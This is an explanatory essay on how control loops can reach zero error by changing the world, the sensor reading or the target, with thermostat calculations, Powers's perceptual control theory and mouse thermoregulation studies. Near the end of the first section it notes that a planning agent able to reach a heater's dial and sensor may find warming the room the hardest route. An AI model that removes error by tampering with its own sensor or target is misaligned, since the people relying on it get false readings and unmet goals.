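# Three ways a control system can reach zero error: changing the world, the sensor or the target

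## How a control loop works and where its error can be removed

A control system measures a quantity, compares the measurement with a target and acts on the difference, which engineers call the error. Home thermostats, cruise control in cars, oil refinery valves and the mechanisms that keep a mammal's body temperature steady all work this way. A small error usually means that the system is doing its job, but the error is only the difference between two signals inside the system, and it shrinks whenever they move closer together. In a cold room, a thermostat's error falls when the heater warms the air. It also falls when a badly placed sensor reads too high or somebody turns down the dial, and either of these can leave the people in the room cold.

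### The parts of the loop

Take a room with an electric heater and a thermostat on the wall. The temperature of the room is the *controlled quantity*, the thing in the world that the system is meant to regulate; call it q. The thermostat has no access to q except through its sensor, which produces a *reading*, p. The reading may differ from the true temperature by some offset, b. The dial supplies the *reference*, r, also called the target or set-point, and the error, e, is the reference minus the reading. The heater warms the room in proportion to the error, and the *gain*, K, is the number of degrees of warming it delivers per degree of error. Anything else that changes the room's temperature, such as the weather or an open window, is a *disturbance*. Here all the disturbances go into one number, d, the temperature at which the room would settle with the heater off. So:

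e = r − p

p = q + b

q = d + Ke

Many household thermostats simply switch a furnace on and off, but a proportional heater is easier to calculate with and the logic carries over. The equations give the temperature at which the room settles and leave out how it gets there. Putting the three together yields

q = (d + K(r − b)) / (1 + K)

e = (r − b − d) / (1 + K)

Suppose the room would be at 5 °C without heating, the dial is set to 20, the gain is 9 and the sensor is accurate. The room settles at 18.5 °C, an error of 1.5 degrees, because 9 × 1.5 gives 13.5 degrees of heating on top of the 5. It stays below 20 because this kind of heater only runs while there is some error. Åström and Murray (2020) derive the general rule in *Feedback Systems*. With purely proportional control, a fraction 1/(1 + gain) of the gap between the target and the unheated temperature remains, which here is a tenth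 of 15 degrees. The usual fix is integral action, in which the controller adds up the error over time and keeps adjusting its output until no error remains.

The loop reduces the effect of disturbances. If a cold night lowers d from 5 to 0, the room cools by half a degree, from 18.5 to 18, whereas an unregulated room would cool by five degrees.

### The lamp and the dial

A lamp under the thermostat might warm the sensor by 5 degrees but barely warm the rest of the room. The property-news outlet RISMedia warns that a thermostat near a heat source may fail to start the furnace in winter while most of the house is cold. With b = 5, the room settles at 14 °C, the sensor reads 19 and the error is 1. The error is smaller than it was without the lamp, but the room is 4.5 degrees colder.

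If we remove the lamp and turn the dial to 15 instead, the room again settles at 14 and the error is again 1. The heater supplies 9 degrees of warming in both cases, so the electricity bill is the same too.

In the solved equation for q, the target and the offset appear only as r − b, so adding 5 to b has exactly the same effect as subtracting 5 from r. Someone who measured only the room's temperature could not tell whether the lamp or the dial had caused a change, however long they measured and whatever the weather. *Multivariable Feedback Control*, by Sigurd Skogestad and Ian Postlethwaite, has the same result for signals that vary over time. The reference and the measurement error reach the output through the same function, with opposite signs, and at high gain the output is approximately the reference minus the measurement error. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh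 and Verghese call that function T and pair it with a function S, through which disturbances reach the output. T and S always sum to 1. For the thermostat, T is 0.9 and S is 0.1.

That sum limits the designer's choices. A loop needs T near 1 to follow its dial closely, but a T near 1 also passes almost all of the sensor's error into the room. Raising the gain makes this slightly worse. With K = 99, the lamp lowers the room's temperature by 4.95 degrees instead of 4.5. Targets and disturbances tend to change slowly while measurement noise changes quickly, so designers usually make the loop follow slow signals and ignore fast ones. But the loop still follows the error from a lamp that stays on all evening, because that error is a slow signal.

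Skogestad and Postlethwaite object to the common practice of defining the error with the measured value, and argue that it should use the actual value. On their definition, the lamp raises the size of the error from 1.5 to 6, which surely describes the room better. Lowering the dial still gives 1, since their definition takes the target as given. But the thermostat has only its own thermometer, and it controls the heater using the reference minus the reading.

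The room's temperature alone doesn't show whether a lamp is heating the thermostat's sensor or the dial has been turned down. A record of the target distinguishes the two cases, because the dial is at 20 degrees in the first and 15 in the second. A second thermometer also distinguishes them. When the lamp is heating the sensor, the thermometer shows 14 while the thermostat shows 19, but when the dial is at 15, the two agree. Other equipment on the same sensor can also reveal the lamp's effect. For example, a cooling fan that starts at 18 degrees would run in a room at 14.

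Chahine and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of a second thermometer to finding biased sensors in heating and ventilation systems. The control loop drives a biased sensor's reading back to its set-point, so an alarm for abnormal readings doesn't go off, but the sensor no longer agrees with related sensors elsewhere in the system. The team trained models on fault-free data to predict each temperature from the others, then looked for days when the predictions failed. On a benchmark from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for a supply-air sensor reading 2 °C too high, the method scored 0.9992 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of faulty from healthy operation and 0.5 means guessing. It would presumably do worse if all the sensors shared the same error.

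A given offset may do little harm. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated a set of buildings that boosted their ventilation when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million, and compared a controller using a noisy, drifting sensor with one that had the true value. Their decisions differed 2.59% of the time, and 7% when the drift was eight times larger, yet the air was about equally good. This may be partly because the boost had little effect even with perfect information, when carbon dioxide still exceeded the limit 41.3% of the time, compared with 48.2% with no boost. The heater in the example has more influence, supplying 13.5 of the room's 18.5 degrees, so a false reading there can do more harm.

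### Shifting a signal and clamping it

The lamp and the dial each shift a signal by a fixed amount and leave the loop running. A more drastic change makes the error independent of the room's temperature. If a fault makes the reading equal the target at every temperature, the error is always zero, so the heater delivers no heat and the room falls to 5 °C. The same thing happens if the target follows the reading, but then the sensor correctly reads 5 °C and the target is also 5 °C.

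*Development of FDD-ON* (Chen, Fricke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a standard vocabulary for faults in heating and ventilation, distinguishes two sensor faults. "Bias" is a reading that consistently deviates from the true value, and "freeze" is a reading that stays constant even when the true value changes. A reading clamped to a fixed target is a freeze at the one value that makes the error zero. A sensor that froze at 18.5 would hold the heater at 13.5 degrees of warming and the room at 18.5, and nobody would notice the fault until the weather changed.

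A change in the weather is therefore a useful test. The last column below gives the room's temperature after d drops from 5 to 0.

| Version | Target | Reading | Error | Room | Room after the cold night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 18.5 | 18 |
| Lamp adds 5 to the sensor | 20 | 19 | 1 | 14 | 13.5 |
| Dial turned to 15 | 15 | 14 | 1 | 14 | 13.5 |
| Reading clamped to target | 20 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
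| Target follows reading | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

With the lamp or the lowered dial, the room is too cold, but the thermostat still works, so the cold night lowers the temperature by only half a degree. In the cases in the two bottom rows of the table, the temperature falls by the full five degrees, as it would with no heater.

Zero error alone does not show that a loop is clamped, because a sensor offset can also produce it. When d is 5 and the room is at 5, an offset of 15 makes the sensor read 20, so the error is zero. If d then fell to 0, an error of 0.5 would appear and the heater would come back on, holding the room at 4.5 degrees, whereas in a clamped loop the heater would stay off.

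The target can also follow the sensor reading only partway. If it moves halfway from 20 towards the reading, every error is half what it would be with the target fixed at 20, which has the same effect as cutting the gain from 9 to 4.5. The room then settles at about 17.3, and the cold night cools it by 0.9 of a degree instead of 0.5. The more closely the target follows the reading, the less gain remains, and a target that follows completely leaves none. Lowering the target to another fixed value doesn't weaken control in this way, because the gain stays the same.

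Integral action makes the clamp harder to spot. A controller that adds up past errors holds its output steady once the error reads zero. If the room was at 20 when the clamp was applied, it stays at 20, and nothing looks wrong until the night turns cold and the room drops to 15. With this controller, the lamp and the lowered dial also give an error of exactly zero while the room is at 15.

Engineers sometimes set a target to the reading on purpose. Brian Hrankowsky writes on ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation, that nearly everyone in his plants uses "bumpless transfer" to mean that the set-point takes the value of the current reading when an operator switches a controller from manual to automatic. The controller then makes no move until the set-point or the reading changes. Honeywell's *UDC 3300 Controller Product Manual* (2000) describes a continuous version,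 in which the target follows the reading for as long as the loop is in manual mode. This is harmless while a person is working the valve, but in automatic mode it would hold the error at zero and the controller would stop correcting the process.

### The three routes

Each way of removing error alters a different part of the loop. The *world route* changes the controlled quantity and leaves the sensor and the target alone, as when the heater runs or someone shuts the window. The *sensor route* changes the relation between the controlled quantity and the reading, either by a shift, as with the lamp, or by a clamp. The *reference route* changes the target value, either by a shift, as when someone turns down the dial, or by a clamp, which makes the target follow the reading.

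Sorting a case under one of these headings depends on what counts as the controlled quantity. The lamp does, after all, warm something, namely the air around the sensor. If the purpose of the thermostat were to keep that pocket of air near 20 degrees, the lamp would be an ordinary disturbance and the loop would have handled it well. The reading is false only because the thermostat is there for the sake of the room, and nothing in the wiring settles that. (For living things the answer is in dispute, since perceptual control theory holds that organisms control their perceptions.)

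Interfering with the comparison itself can also produce a zero error. The sensor may read 5 and the dial 20, both correctly, while a fault in the subtraction sends a zero to the heater. A wrong software setting could cause this, and Chen and colleagues count improper settings as faults alongside broken components. Anyone who can see both values can detect the fault by redoing the subtraction. Trouble on the output side, by contrast, usually doesn't remove the error. Åström and Murray explain that when a motor or valve reaches its limit, the loop no longer responds to the process. The error that persists is a visible symptom of the problem.

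The definitions don't specify who makes the change, and sometimes the system is designed to make it itself. *Thermostat Interface and Usability* (Meier, Aragon and colleagues, 2010) dates the first automatic setback thermostat to 1906. Its clock turned the target down at night and up again in the morning. The "anticipator" of 1924 improved the room's temperature by making the sensor read too high. While the furnace ran, an electric current warmed the thermostat's sensing coil, so the furnace shut off early and the heat left in the furnace and ducts warmed the room the rest of the way.

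Owners make such changes too. A moderator at the home-inspection site InspectAPedia described rotating an old mercury thermostat on the wall until "50", the lowest setting on its dial, meant about 40 °F. This sensor offset had the same effect as lowering the target below the dial's limit. In large plants, the set-point often comes from another machine, a higher-level controller.

An attacker can exploit the same points in the loop. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor weaknesses, points out that the loop's own corrections then cause the damage, as when a stabiliser receives false feedback from its motion sensors, overcompensates and causes shaking.

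A designer fixed in advance what would change in the clock thermostat and the anticipator, and by how much. An ordinary thermostat is even more limited. Its only output goes to the heater, and it has no connection to its own dial or sensor, so it can remove error only by warming the room. An agent that plans ahead and can reach the heater, dial and sensor may find that warming the room is the hardest way to remove the error.

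## What perceptual control theory says about the three routes

Perceptual control theory describes living things as control loops that control their sensor readings rather than the world itself. Its founder, William Powers, was a medical physicist who built control systems at a veterans' hospital in Chicago and began applying them to human behaviour in 1953. Powers wrote in *The Control of Perception* (1973) that "Behavior is the process by which organisms control their input sensory data."

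The argument starts from the fact that an organism that repeated the same movements would get different results each time, because wind, friction and tired muscles all change what a movement achieves. A driver who held the steering wheel in one position would soon leave the road. Drivers instead turn the wheel as much as needed to keep the view through the windscreen as they want it.

Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers, argues that an organism's reference arises inside it and that nobody else can set it directly. He blames a diagram for psychologists' failure to see this. Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) showed the reference as an "input" arriving from outside, which suits machines because people set their targets, but psychologists took the arrow for a stimulus. A pilot can hold the artificial horizon above its mark to lose height. A navigator who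 remembers that magnetic north lies west of true north can hold the compass several degrees off the intended course. In the thermostat's equations, the navigator compensates for a false reading by changing the target, adding the known offset b to r so that r − b equals the intended value.

### The test for the controlled variable

An observer can't see another person's reference, so Powers devised a test to find out what a person controls. The observer guesses at a variable, disturbs it, and works out how far it would move if nobody resisted. If it moves that far, nobody is controlling it. If it hardly moves, the observer looks for the action that cancelled the disturbance, and then blocks the person's view of the variable. Control should then fail, and if it doesn't, the guess was wrong.

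Powers imagines a passenger who tugs at the steering wheel on a straight road. The car stays in its lane and the wheel stays roughly where it was, so the driver might be controlling the position of either. To find out which, the passenger hides the wheel behind cardboard and turns it when the driver says "left" or "right", while still adding tugs. The driver still cancels the tugs without seeing or feeling the wheel, so the wheel's position isn't the controlled variable. If the road is hidden instead, the driver can no longer control the car.

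A driving simulator would allow a finer test. Powers expected that if the experimenter shifted the picture sideways relative to the car's computed position, the driver would hold the picture still while the computed car drifted off course. The shift would act like the lamp under the thermostat, changing what the driver sees but not the car's computed position.

Powers published tracking experiments in 1978. In one of them, a practised subject held a control stick and watched four short bars of light moving up and down side by side. Sixty times a second, a computer set each bar's position by adding the stick's effect to a random disturbance, which was different for each bar. The disturbances changed slowly, at no more than about 0.2 cycles a second, and the subject could sense them only through the bars. Moving the stick pushed two bars one way and the other two the opposite way. The subject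 chose one bar and tried to keep it still.

Powers measured the result with a stability factor:

S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

The expected variance is the variance the bar would have if the hand's movements were unrelated to the disturbance. For bars that the subject ignored, S was close to 0 on ten-minute runs. For a controlled bar, S was typically between −4 and −9, meaning the bar strayed a fifth to a tenth as far as expected. Covering the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard ended the control, but covering the others made no difference.

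In the single-bar task, subjects kept the bar within about 2% of the screen's full range. Powers estimated their gain at 30 or more, which by the heater's formula leaves at most about 1/31 of a disturbance uncorrected. The stick's position had a correlation above 0.99 with the invisible disturbance, but the bar's position usually had a correlation below 0.1 with either of them. So a psychologist looking for the stimulus behind the hand's movements would have dismissed the bar, even though it was the subject's only source of information.

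These results are unusually clean for psychology, but they come from a task in which the experimenter asked people to control something. They don't show how much of ordinary life works the same way.

### When one loop sets another's target

Powers arranges control loops in a hierarchy. A higher loop has no muscles of its own, and its output becomes the target of the loops below it. Powers writes that "the command is not to do, but to sense," because the target specifies what a lower loop should perceive.

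Suppose a gust pushes a car to the right. The driver's top loop in this example controls the car's position in its lane. Its error changes the target for the loop below, which controls the felt angle of the steering wheel. That angle no longer matches its target, and this error changes the targets of spinal loops that control the strain in the arm tendons. The muscles contract until the strain matches its new target, which turns the wheel left and brings the car back. As the gust dies away, the lower loops' targets return to their earlier values.

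The wheel loop's target has to move if the car is to stay on the road, but somebody who recorded only that loop would see the target move and might suspect the reference route. Powers proposes a way to observe the two layers. A quick tug at the wheel should meet resistance at once, and stronger resistance after a delay, when the car has visibly shifted in its lane. A side wind doesn't pull at the wheel, so it should produce only the delayed response. In his experience, the layers separate well only in thoroughly practised behaviour.

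The same arrangement can overcome a bad sensor. With the lamp under the thermostat and the dial at 20, the room settles at 14 °C. An occupant who feels cold can turn up the dial. At about 26.7, the room reaches 20 and the thermostat reads 25. An occupant who goes by the thermostat's display would stop at about 21.1, when the display shows 20 and the room is at 15. Both occupants act as a higher loop, but only the one who feels the cold has a perception that the lamp doesn't affect. Powers's hierarchy is still vulnerable to bad sensors because he builds each higher perception out of signals from the levels below, so a false signal low down affects every perception above it unless other signals contradict it.

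Changing a lower loop's target is ordinary control when it brings the quantity the higher loop controls closer to that loop's target. Lowering the thermostat at bedtime meets this condition if the household wants to sleep in a cool room and save fuel.

### What holds the top in place

Powers's 1979 version has ten levels, from the raw intensity of a sensation up to "system concepts" such as a self or a science, though he attached little importance to the exact list. No loop above the top level supplies its targets. Powers wrote that his answer to this problem was "essentially to ignore it", though he mentioned that the targets might come from memory or some built-in source. Leaving out the target wouldn't solve the problem, because a loop without a reference signal acts as if its target were zero.

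A top loop could therefore get rid of any error by lowering its own target, and no higher loop would detect the loss. In Powers's theory, a separate *reorganizing system* outside the hierarchy resists this. It senses bodily variables, such as blood sugar, temperature and blood carbon dioxide, and compares them with inherited targets, which he calls *intrinsic references*. While they differ, it makes random changes to the brain's connections. The changes come faster when the difference is large and stop when it is gone.

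The bacterium *E. coli* finds food in much the same way. It can't steer, so it swims in a straight line and occasionally tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. It tumbles later if the concentration of food is rising and sooner if it is falling. Powers estimates that a bacterium able to steer would move towards the food only about 30% faster.

Suppose a person's target for eating dropped to zero. The loops that control meals would have no error, so they would do nothing. But blood sugar would fall, and the rewiring would start and continue until a new arrangement got the person eating again or the person died. Lowering the target would not solve the problem because the body would still need food.

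Intrinsic references of this kind don't protect a novelist's target for how good a book should be, because a novelist who settles for a worse book eats as well as before. Powers also suggested that the inherited list might include a limit on the total error in the brain. Reorganization would then tend to keep any change that lowered a difficult target, since lowering the target reduces total error as effectively as meeting it. This doesn't seem to have worried Powers. He wrote that a wise person doesn't put up with error for years but redefines the controlled quantity so that it can be held near its target. He applied this advice to his own 36-year campaign for control theory by deciding that he was "making progress".

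Powers assigns the intrinsic references to DNA, where random rewiring presumably can't reach them. The search ends when the *sensed* error is gone, so if rewiring could alter the blood-sugar sensor or its target, a change there could end the search just as a meal does. Powers allows that the reorganizing system could be part of the system it rewires, which makes it less certain that the references are protected. He also says that he doesn't know much about reorganization, and that random change may prove too slow to account for how people develop.

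### Imagination

A higher loop normally sends a target to lower loops, which act until the matching perception comes back up. In Powers's 1988 account of imagination, the target instead returns directly to the higher loop as though it were the perception, without reaching the lower loops. The higher loop therefore receives the result at once, without any muscle movement.

In the earlier book Powers discusses chess and planning under this heading. Chess shows how short-circuiting one level lets the level above rehearse. When a player imagines a knight on a new square, the target "knight there" becomes the perception, so the reading at that level equals the target by construction, as in the clamped thermostat. The level above can still have an error. If it controls the king's safety and the imagined position leaves the king exposed, its error remains and the player tries another move.

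The result is more or less convincing depending on the level at which the signal turns back. At a high level, it gives a sense that something is happening without the vivid detail, which is how thinking and planning usually feel. Powers associates lower levels with hallucinations and vivid dreams. A thermostat with a clamped sensor is more like somebody hallucinating than somebody planning, because no other signal in the loop conflicts with the false one.

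Imagining something also does not meet the body's needs. Imagining dinner may bring the error to zero in a loop that controls the thought of dinner, but blood sugar keeps falling.

### Whether it matters how a perception arises

Some of what Powers writes could be read to mean that organisms, because they control their perceptions, don't care how those perceptions come about. He remarks that *E. coli* "doesn't care where it gets its lunch", and explains that a control system doesn't need to sense the cause of a disturbance because it corrects the deviation whatever the cause.

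For a single loop, such as the thermostat with the lamp under it, the conclusion is right. Powers defines the controlled quantity as whatever in the environment corresponds to the perceptual signal, so by his definition the lamp only changes which quantity is controlled. Whether the reading is false depends on the loop's purpose. A machine's designer decides that purpose and picks a sensor so that controlling the reading also controls something the owner wants. An organism has no owner, but its intrinsic references are probably the nearest equivalent.

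An organism has many loops, and a change that satisfies one can create an error in another. If somebody shifted the windscreen view in a real car, the driver would soon feel the tyres on the verge and see through the side window that the hedge was too close. People can also control their perception of what causes their other perceptions. Powers's hierarchy has a level for relationships, including cause and effect, so a pianist could have a target such as "they are clapping because I played well". Recorded applause would satisfy a loop that controlled only the loudness of the clapping, but the loop that controls for the cause would be in error as soon as the pianist found the loudspeaker.

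The pianist has to find the loudspeaker before objecting. Under Powers's theory, a person would have no grounds for objecting if every perception agreed and the body lacked nothing, and Powers accepts something close to this. He thinks people know the outside world only through models, which they check by acting and seeing whether their perceptions change as expected. He argues that finding out we were wrong should *increase* our confidence that we are in touch with reality, and that we should worry when we can no longer detect our mistakes.

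Detecting a discrepancy changes what a person does only if it puts some control loop into error. Cinema audiences, for example, know that the people on the screen are actors, but they stay in their seats. Whether a given agent will accept a false perception therefore depends on what else it perceives and which of those perceptions have targets. The principle that agents control perceptions doesn't settle this.

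### Objections to the theory

Robertson and Powers, in *Introduction to Modern Psychology* (1990), recall two objections to Wiener's proposal that living things work by negative feedback: that such creatures could never change, and that feedback might explain physiology but not thought. The hierarchy addresses both, at least in theory, because a loop with a moving target produces change and the higher levels handle plans and principles.

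A more technical complaint was that any loop with a gain above one must oscillate out of control. Powers traced this to an analysis that lets the output jump to its newly calculated value at every step. If the output moves only a fraction of the way each step, the loop can be stable. The best fraction is 1/(1 + gain), and endless oscillation begins at twice that. For a gain of 30, the best fraction is about 3%, and endless oscillation begins at about 6.5%.

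Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and the safety of brain-like AI, raises objections that are harder to answer. He was criticising *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series by the bloggers SlimeMoldTimeMold that makes feedback loops the basis of all psychology, but much of his criticism also applies to Powers. Byrnes doubts that the brain has a unifying theory. Nobody expects one principle to explain both the shoulder's ball-and-socket joint and how the kidney filters blood.

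Byrnes also thinks that explaining behaviour by errors can become empty. Eating when hungry does correct something, but if a beautiful view gives pleasure by correcting a shortage of beautiful views, and heroin by correcting a shortage of heroin, then the explanation fits anything. Powers had already warned against assuming that any given behaviour involves control, and said that without the test for the controlled variable his theory would be an untestable fantasy. To claim that somebody controls their supply of beautiful views, a follower of Powers would have to disturb the supply and show that the person resists. This is a good reply as far as it goes, but it requires control theorists to run many tests. Byrnes also objects that emotions aren't error signals, since angry people often look for more reasons to be angry. This objection has less force against Powers, who treats an emotion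 as a thought combined with bodily sensations.

Another of Byrnes's examples is a person who avoids drinking before a journey so as not to need a toilet later. The bladder's control loop has no error yet, so that loop alone can't explain the behavior. Byrnes's explanation is that the brain predicts consequences and has learned to value some of them over others. Powers could say that a higher loop imagines the journey and lowers the target for drinking. That explanation fits the example, but perhaps too easily, because Powers concedes that the level of his hierarchy that runs programs could imitate any organization, and a level that flexible can accommodate almost any observation.

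The objection that matters most for the three routes concerns the hunger neurons of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. A hormone from an empty stomach excites them, while hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. These neurons affect hunger, pain tolerance and body heat production. Byrnes agrees that this is feedback, but his answer to whether it has a set-point, a comparator and an error signal is "kinda, but not really". He points to a literature on "settling points", levels at which a system comes to rest because opposing influences balance. For example, the thermostat's room settles at 5 °C when the heater is off, though nothing stores that number. Such a system has no target to lower. Its resting level can change only if one of the influences changes or the system responds to it more or less strongly, so the distinction between the reference route and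 the other two largely disappears.

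## Body temperature: warming up, false cold signals and a lowered set-point

Body temperature is the usual textbook example of a biological set-point, and Powers counted it among the variables with inherited targets. Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, notes that people usually keep their deep body temperature within a few tenths of a degree in very different surroundings. In mice and rats, experimenters can interfere with almost any part of this control system, by cooling the room, drugging the cold sensors in the skin, or switching on brain cells that make the animal settle at a much lower body temperature.

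### How a mammal stays warm

A mammal has temperature sensors in its skin, brain and internal organs, including the stomach and the large veins of the abdomen. Most skin sensors respond to cold, while most brain sensors respond to warmth. Signals from the skin travel up the spinal cord and through the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem, to the preoptic area at the front of the hypothalamus. Warm-sensitive neurons there suppress heat production. When they become less active, the animal shivers, burns fuel in a heat-producing tissue called brown fat, and narrows the blood vessels in its skin so that less heat escapes. When they become more active, the vessels widen and the animal loses more heat.

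Animals also look for warmth. Romanovsky explains that this behaviour depends mostly on skin temperature, while shivering and the other automatic responses depend more on deep temperature. Walking to a warmer spot takes little energy, so a mouse can do it as soon as it feels cold, whereas shivering takes a lot.

Tajino, Hosokawa and colleagues (2011), in *Cooling-Sensitive TRPM8 Is Thermostat of Skin Temperature against Cooling*, put mice in a cage with half the floor at 35 °C. The mice spent more time on the warm half when the room was at 10 °C than at 27 °C. The increase was smaller in mice without TRPM8, a channel in the skin's nerve endings that opens when the temperature falls below about 28 °C. Menthol also opens this channel, which is why mint feels cool.

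The team also lowered the room temperature from 27 to 10 °C for mice that had no warm floor. The skin on their backs fell from 34.2 to 24.1 °C, but their core temperature stayed near 36.5 °C. Because the cold hardly changed core temperature, Powers's test for the controlled variable implies that the mice were controlling it rather than skin temperature. The paper's title nevertheless calls TRPM8 a thermostat of skin temperature. That description fits the soles of the feet, which a mouse can warm by moving to a warmer spot, better than it fits the back.

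### False cold and hidden cold

Menthol on a mouse's skin acts much like an ice pack under a room's thermostat. In *Application of menthol to the skin of whole trunk in mice* (2007), Tajino, Matsumura and colleagues spread a 1–10% solution over the trunks of mice. The animals' core temperature was higher from 20 minutes to two hours afterwards. They used more oxygen, their muscles showed shivering-like activity, the vessels in their tails narrowed and they sought out heat. Diclofenac, a drug that reduces fever, made no difference, so the rise wasn't a fever.

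The 2011 experiment repeated this in mice with and without the receptor, TRPM8. At a comfortable room temperature of 27 °C, 600 microlitres of 10% menthol raised core temperature by 1.3 °C and skin temperature by 0.4 °C, and both rises depended on TRPM8. The mice didn't need the extra heat. Tajino and colleagues point out that warming the skin doesn't remove the menthol, so the response can't cancel its own cause.

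Menthol creates an error where there was none, but drugs that block the cold sensor TRPM8 can remove an error by hiding real cold. Knowlton, Daniels and colleagues (2011), in *Pharmacological Blockade of TRPM8 Ion Channels Alters Cold and Cold Pain Responses*, injected mice with a blocker called PBMC. A dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram lowered core temperature by less than 1 °C, and the mice recovered within three hours. A dose of 20 milligrams per kilogram lowered it by more than 6 °C within 45 minutes. Neither dose affected mice without TRPM8, so it is unlikely that the drug was simply poisoning the animals.

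A fall of 6 °C seems to be exceptional. Gavva, Davis and colleagues (2012), in *Transient receptor potential melastatin 8 (TRPM8) channels are involved in body temperature*, gave five other blockers by mouth to rats kept at about 20 °C. The largest falls ranged from 0.47 °C, with 3 mg/kg of one drug, to 0.98 °C, with 100 mg/kg of another. The latter drug lowered the temperature of mice by 0.73 °C. The drugs differ in strength and the teams gave them by different routes, so the doses aren't comparable.

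A drug that blocks cold receptors should affect body temperature only when there is cold for the receptors to detect. Almeida and colleagues tested this in *Pharmacological blockade of the cold receptor TRPM8* (2012) with a blocker called M8-B. A low dose had no effect on rats kept constantly warm or constantly cold, but it lowered the temperature of rats that were warm during the infusion and moved to the cold straight afterwards. This is probably because warm skin has a good blood supply, which delivers the drug, and the cold then produces a signal for the drug to block. M8-B weakened every response the team studied, including choosing a warm place, narrowing the tail vessels and producing heat in brown fat. Romanovsky, whose laboratory worked on the drug as a possible way of cooling stroke patients, told Scientific American that "the body stops defending its temperature."

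A false cold signal can also be useful. *TRPM8-driven thermogenesis by menthol* (2025) reports that mice given 10% menthol before or during cold exposure stayed warmer than untreated mice in the same cold, and that the effect was weaker in mice without TRPM8. Similarly, the thermostat's room settles at 18.5 °C with the dial at 20, but a sensor that read about 1.7 degrees too low would make the heater work harder and bring the room to 20.

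### A much lower target

In 2020, Takahashi, Sunagawa and colleagues in Japan reported a group of neurons that can put a mouse into something like hibernation (*A discrete neuronal circuit induces a hibernation-like state in rodents*). They named the cells Q neurons, for "quiescence-inducing". They used a virus to give the cells an artificial receptor, so that a drug that otherwise has little effect would activate them. After a single injection of 1 milligram per kilogram in a room at 20 °C, the mice's body temperature stayed below 30 °C for more than two days. The mice moved and ate little, and their hearts slowed. Their oxygen use took about a week to return fully to normal.

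An animal could become this cold because its target has fallen, or because it responds more weakly to the same target. To separate the two, Takahashi and colleagues used a model with two equations, taking oxygen use as a measure of heat production:

oxygen use = G × (body temperature − room temperature)

oxygen use = H × (set-point − body temperature)

In the first equation, which describes heat loss, G is the rate at which heat escapes for each degree of difference between the body and the room. In the second, which describes the animal's response, H is the extra heat it produces for each degree below its set-point. Measurements at one room temperature can't give both H and the set-point, because a strong response to a low set-point and a weak response to a high one could produce the same heat. The team therefore measured mice in rooms from 8 to 32 °C and plotted oxygen use against body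 temperature. The steepness of the line gives H. The set-point is the body temperature at which the line reaches zero oxygen use, which is an extrapolation, since a living mouse always uses some.

Each range in the table has an 89% probability of containing the value, under the team's statistical model. Oxygen consumption is in millilitres per gram of body weight per hour.

| Quantity | Normal | With Q neurons active |
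|---|---|---|
| Set-point (°C) | 36.04–36.60 | 26.83–29.13 |
| H, response per degree | 3.43–8.72 | 0.181–0.369 |
| G, heat loss per degree | 0.212–0.221 | 0.182–0.220 |

So the set-point fell by about 8.4 °C, and H fell by about 95%. Heat escaped at much the same rate as before.

Setting the two equations equal gives the same formula as the thermostat's, with the room temperature in place of d and H divided by G as the gain K:

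body temperature = (room temperature + K × set-point) / (1 + K)

Values near the middle of the ranges give a gain of about 25 for a normal mouse and 1.3 for one with active Q neurons. In a room at 20 °C, the formula predicts body temperatures of 35.7 °C and 24.5 °C respectively. Lowering the set-point alone would give 27.7 °C, and weakening the response alone would give 29.2 °C. The lower set-point therefore accounts for only part of the cooling. The loss of gain also makes body temperature depend more on room temperature. If the room cooled from 24 to 16 °C, a normal mouse would cool by about 0.3 °C and one with active Q neurons by about 3.5 °C.

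The mice's behaviour supports the idea of a lowered set-point. Their tails warmed at the start, so they were shedding heat while their bodies cooled. In a room at 28 °C they lay stretched out, as mice do in hot places. Mice in daily torpor, a shorter cooling that fasting brings on, sat curled up at the same room temperature. Daily torpor comes mainly from a weaker response and barely changes the set-point. When the researchers cooled the room to 12 °C, a mouse with active Q neurons curled up, shivered and used more oxygen. Anaesthetised mice did none of this.

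The numerical estimates are less certain than the behaviour. For the induced state, the estimates of H and the set-point rest on only three room temperatures (16, 20 and 24 °C). The researchers also did not randomise the experiments, and they were not blinded to which treatment each mouse had received.

The method also can't distinguish a lowered target from a false reading. As with the dial and the lamp, a set-point 8 degrees lower and a warmth signal 8 degrees too high would produce the same line on the graph. A false warmth signal would also explain the warm tail and the stretched posture. This is plausible because Takahashi and colleagues found that many Q neurons seem to belong to a known group of warm-sensitive neurons, so activating them may imitate the signal of an overheated brain.

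### Fever and other shifted targets

In a fever, the target temperature appears to rise. Infection leads the body to produce prostaglandin E2, a signalling molecule that acts on the preoptic area. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction* (2026), an article on teaching physiology, describes a patient whose target rises from 37 to 39 °C. At 37 °C the patient feels cold, shivers and reaches for blankets, and these responses stop once body temperature reaches 39 °C. By this account, the control system works normally but brings the body to a higher temperature.

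Researchers are still working out which cells are involved. Earlier studies had implicated three of the four receptors for prostaglandin E2 in fever, but *EP3 is the only prostaglandin E receptor required for lipopolysaccharide-induced fever* (2026) reports that only EP3 is needed, at least for fever caused by a bacterial toxin. *Prolonged activation of EP3 receptor-expressing preoptic neurons underlies torpor responses* (Machado, Raffin and colleagues, 2023) traces torpor, in which the animal cools, to prolonged activity in the neurons that carry this receptor. Fever and torpor may therefore result from opposite changes in the same cells.

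But fever also involves the signals from the temperature sensors. Normally, a rising body temperature sets off sweating and widens the skin's blood vessels, which would stop a fever before it developed. Blomqvist (2024), in *Prostaglandin E2 production in the brainstem parabrachial nucleus facilitates the febrile response*, discusses two studies that suggest where the body suppresses this defence. They found that prostaglandin E2 acts on the parabrachial nucleus as well as the preoptic area, and so affects temperature signals on their way to the hypothalamus. Saying that fever raises the set-point describes the result correctly, but part of the cause may be a change in these signals.

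A 2026 review of heatstroke, *The neural thermostat malfunction*, describes a similar case. When researchers silenced TRPC4, a channel that helps certain preoptic neurons detect warmth, the animals had a higher core temperature even at rest, coped worse with heat and developed stronger fevers. The review treats TRPC4 as necessary for maintaining the set-point, but silencing it disabled part of a sensor.

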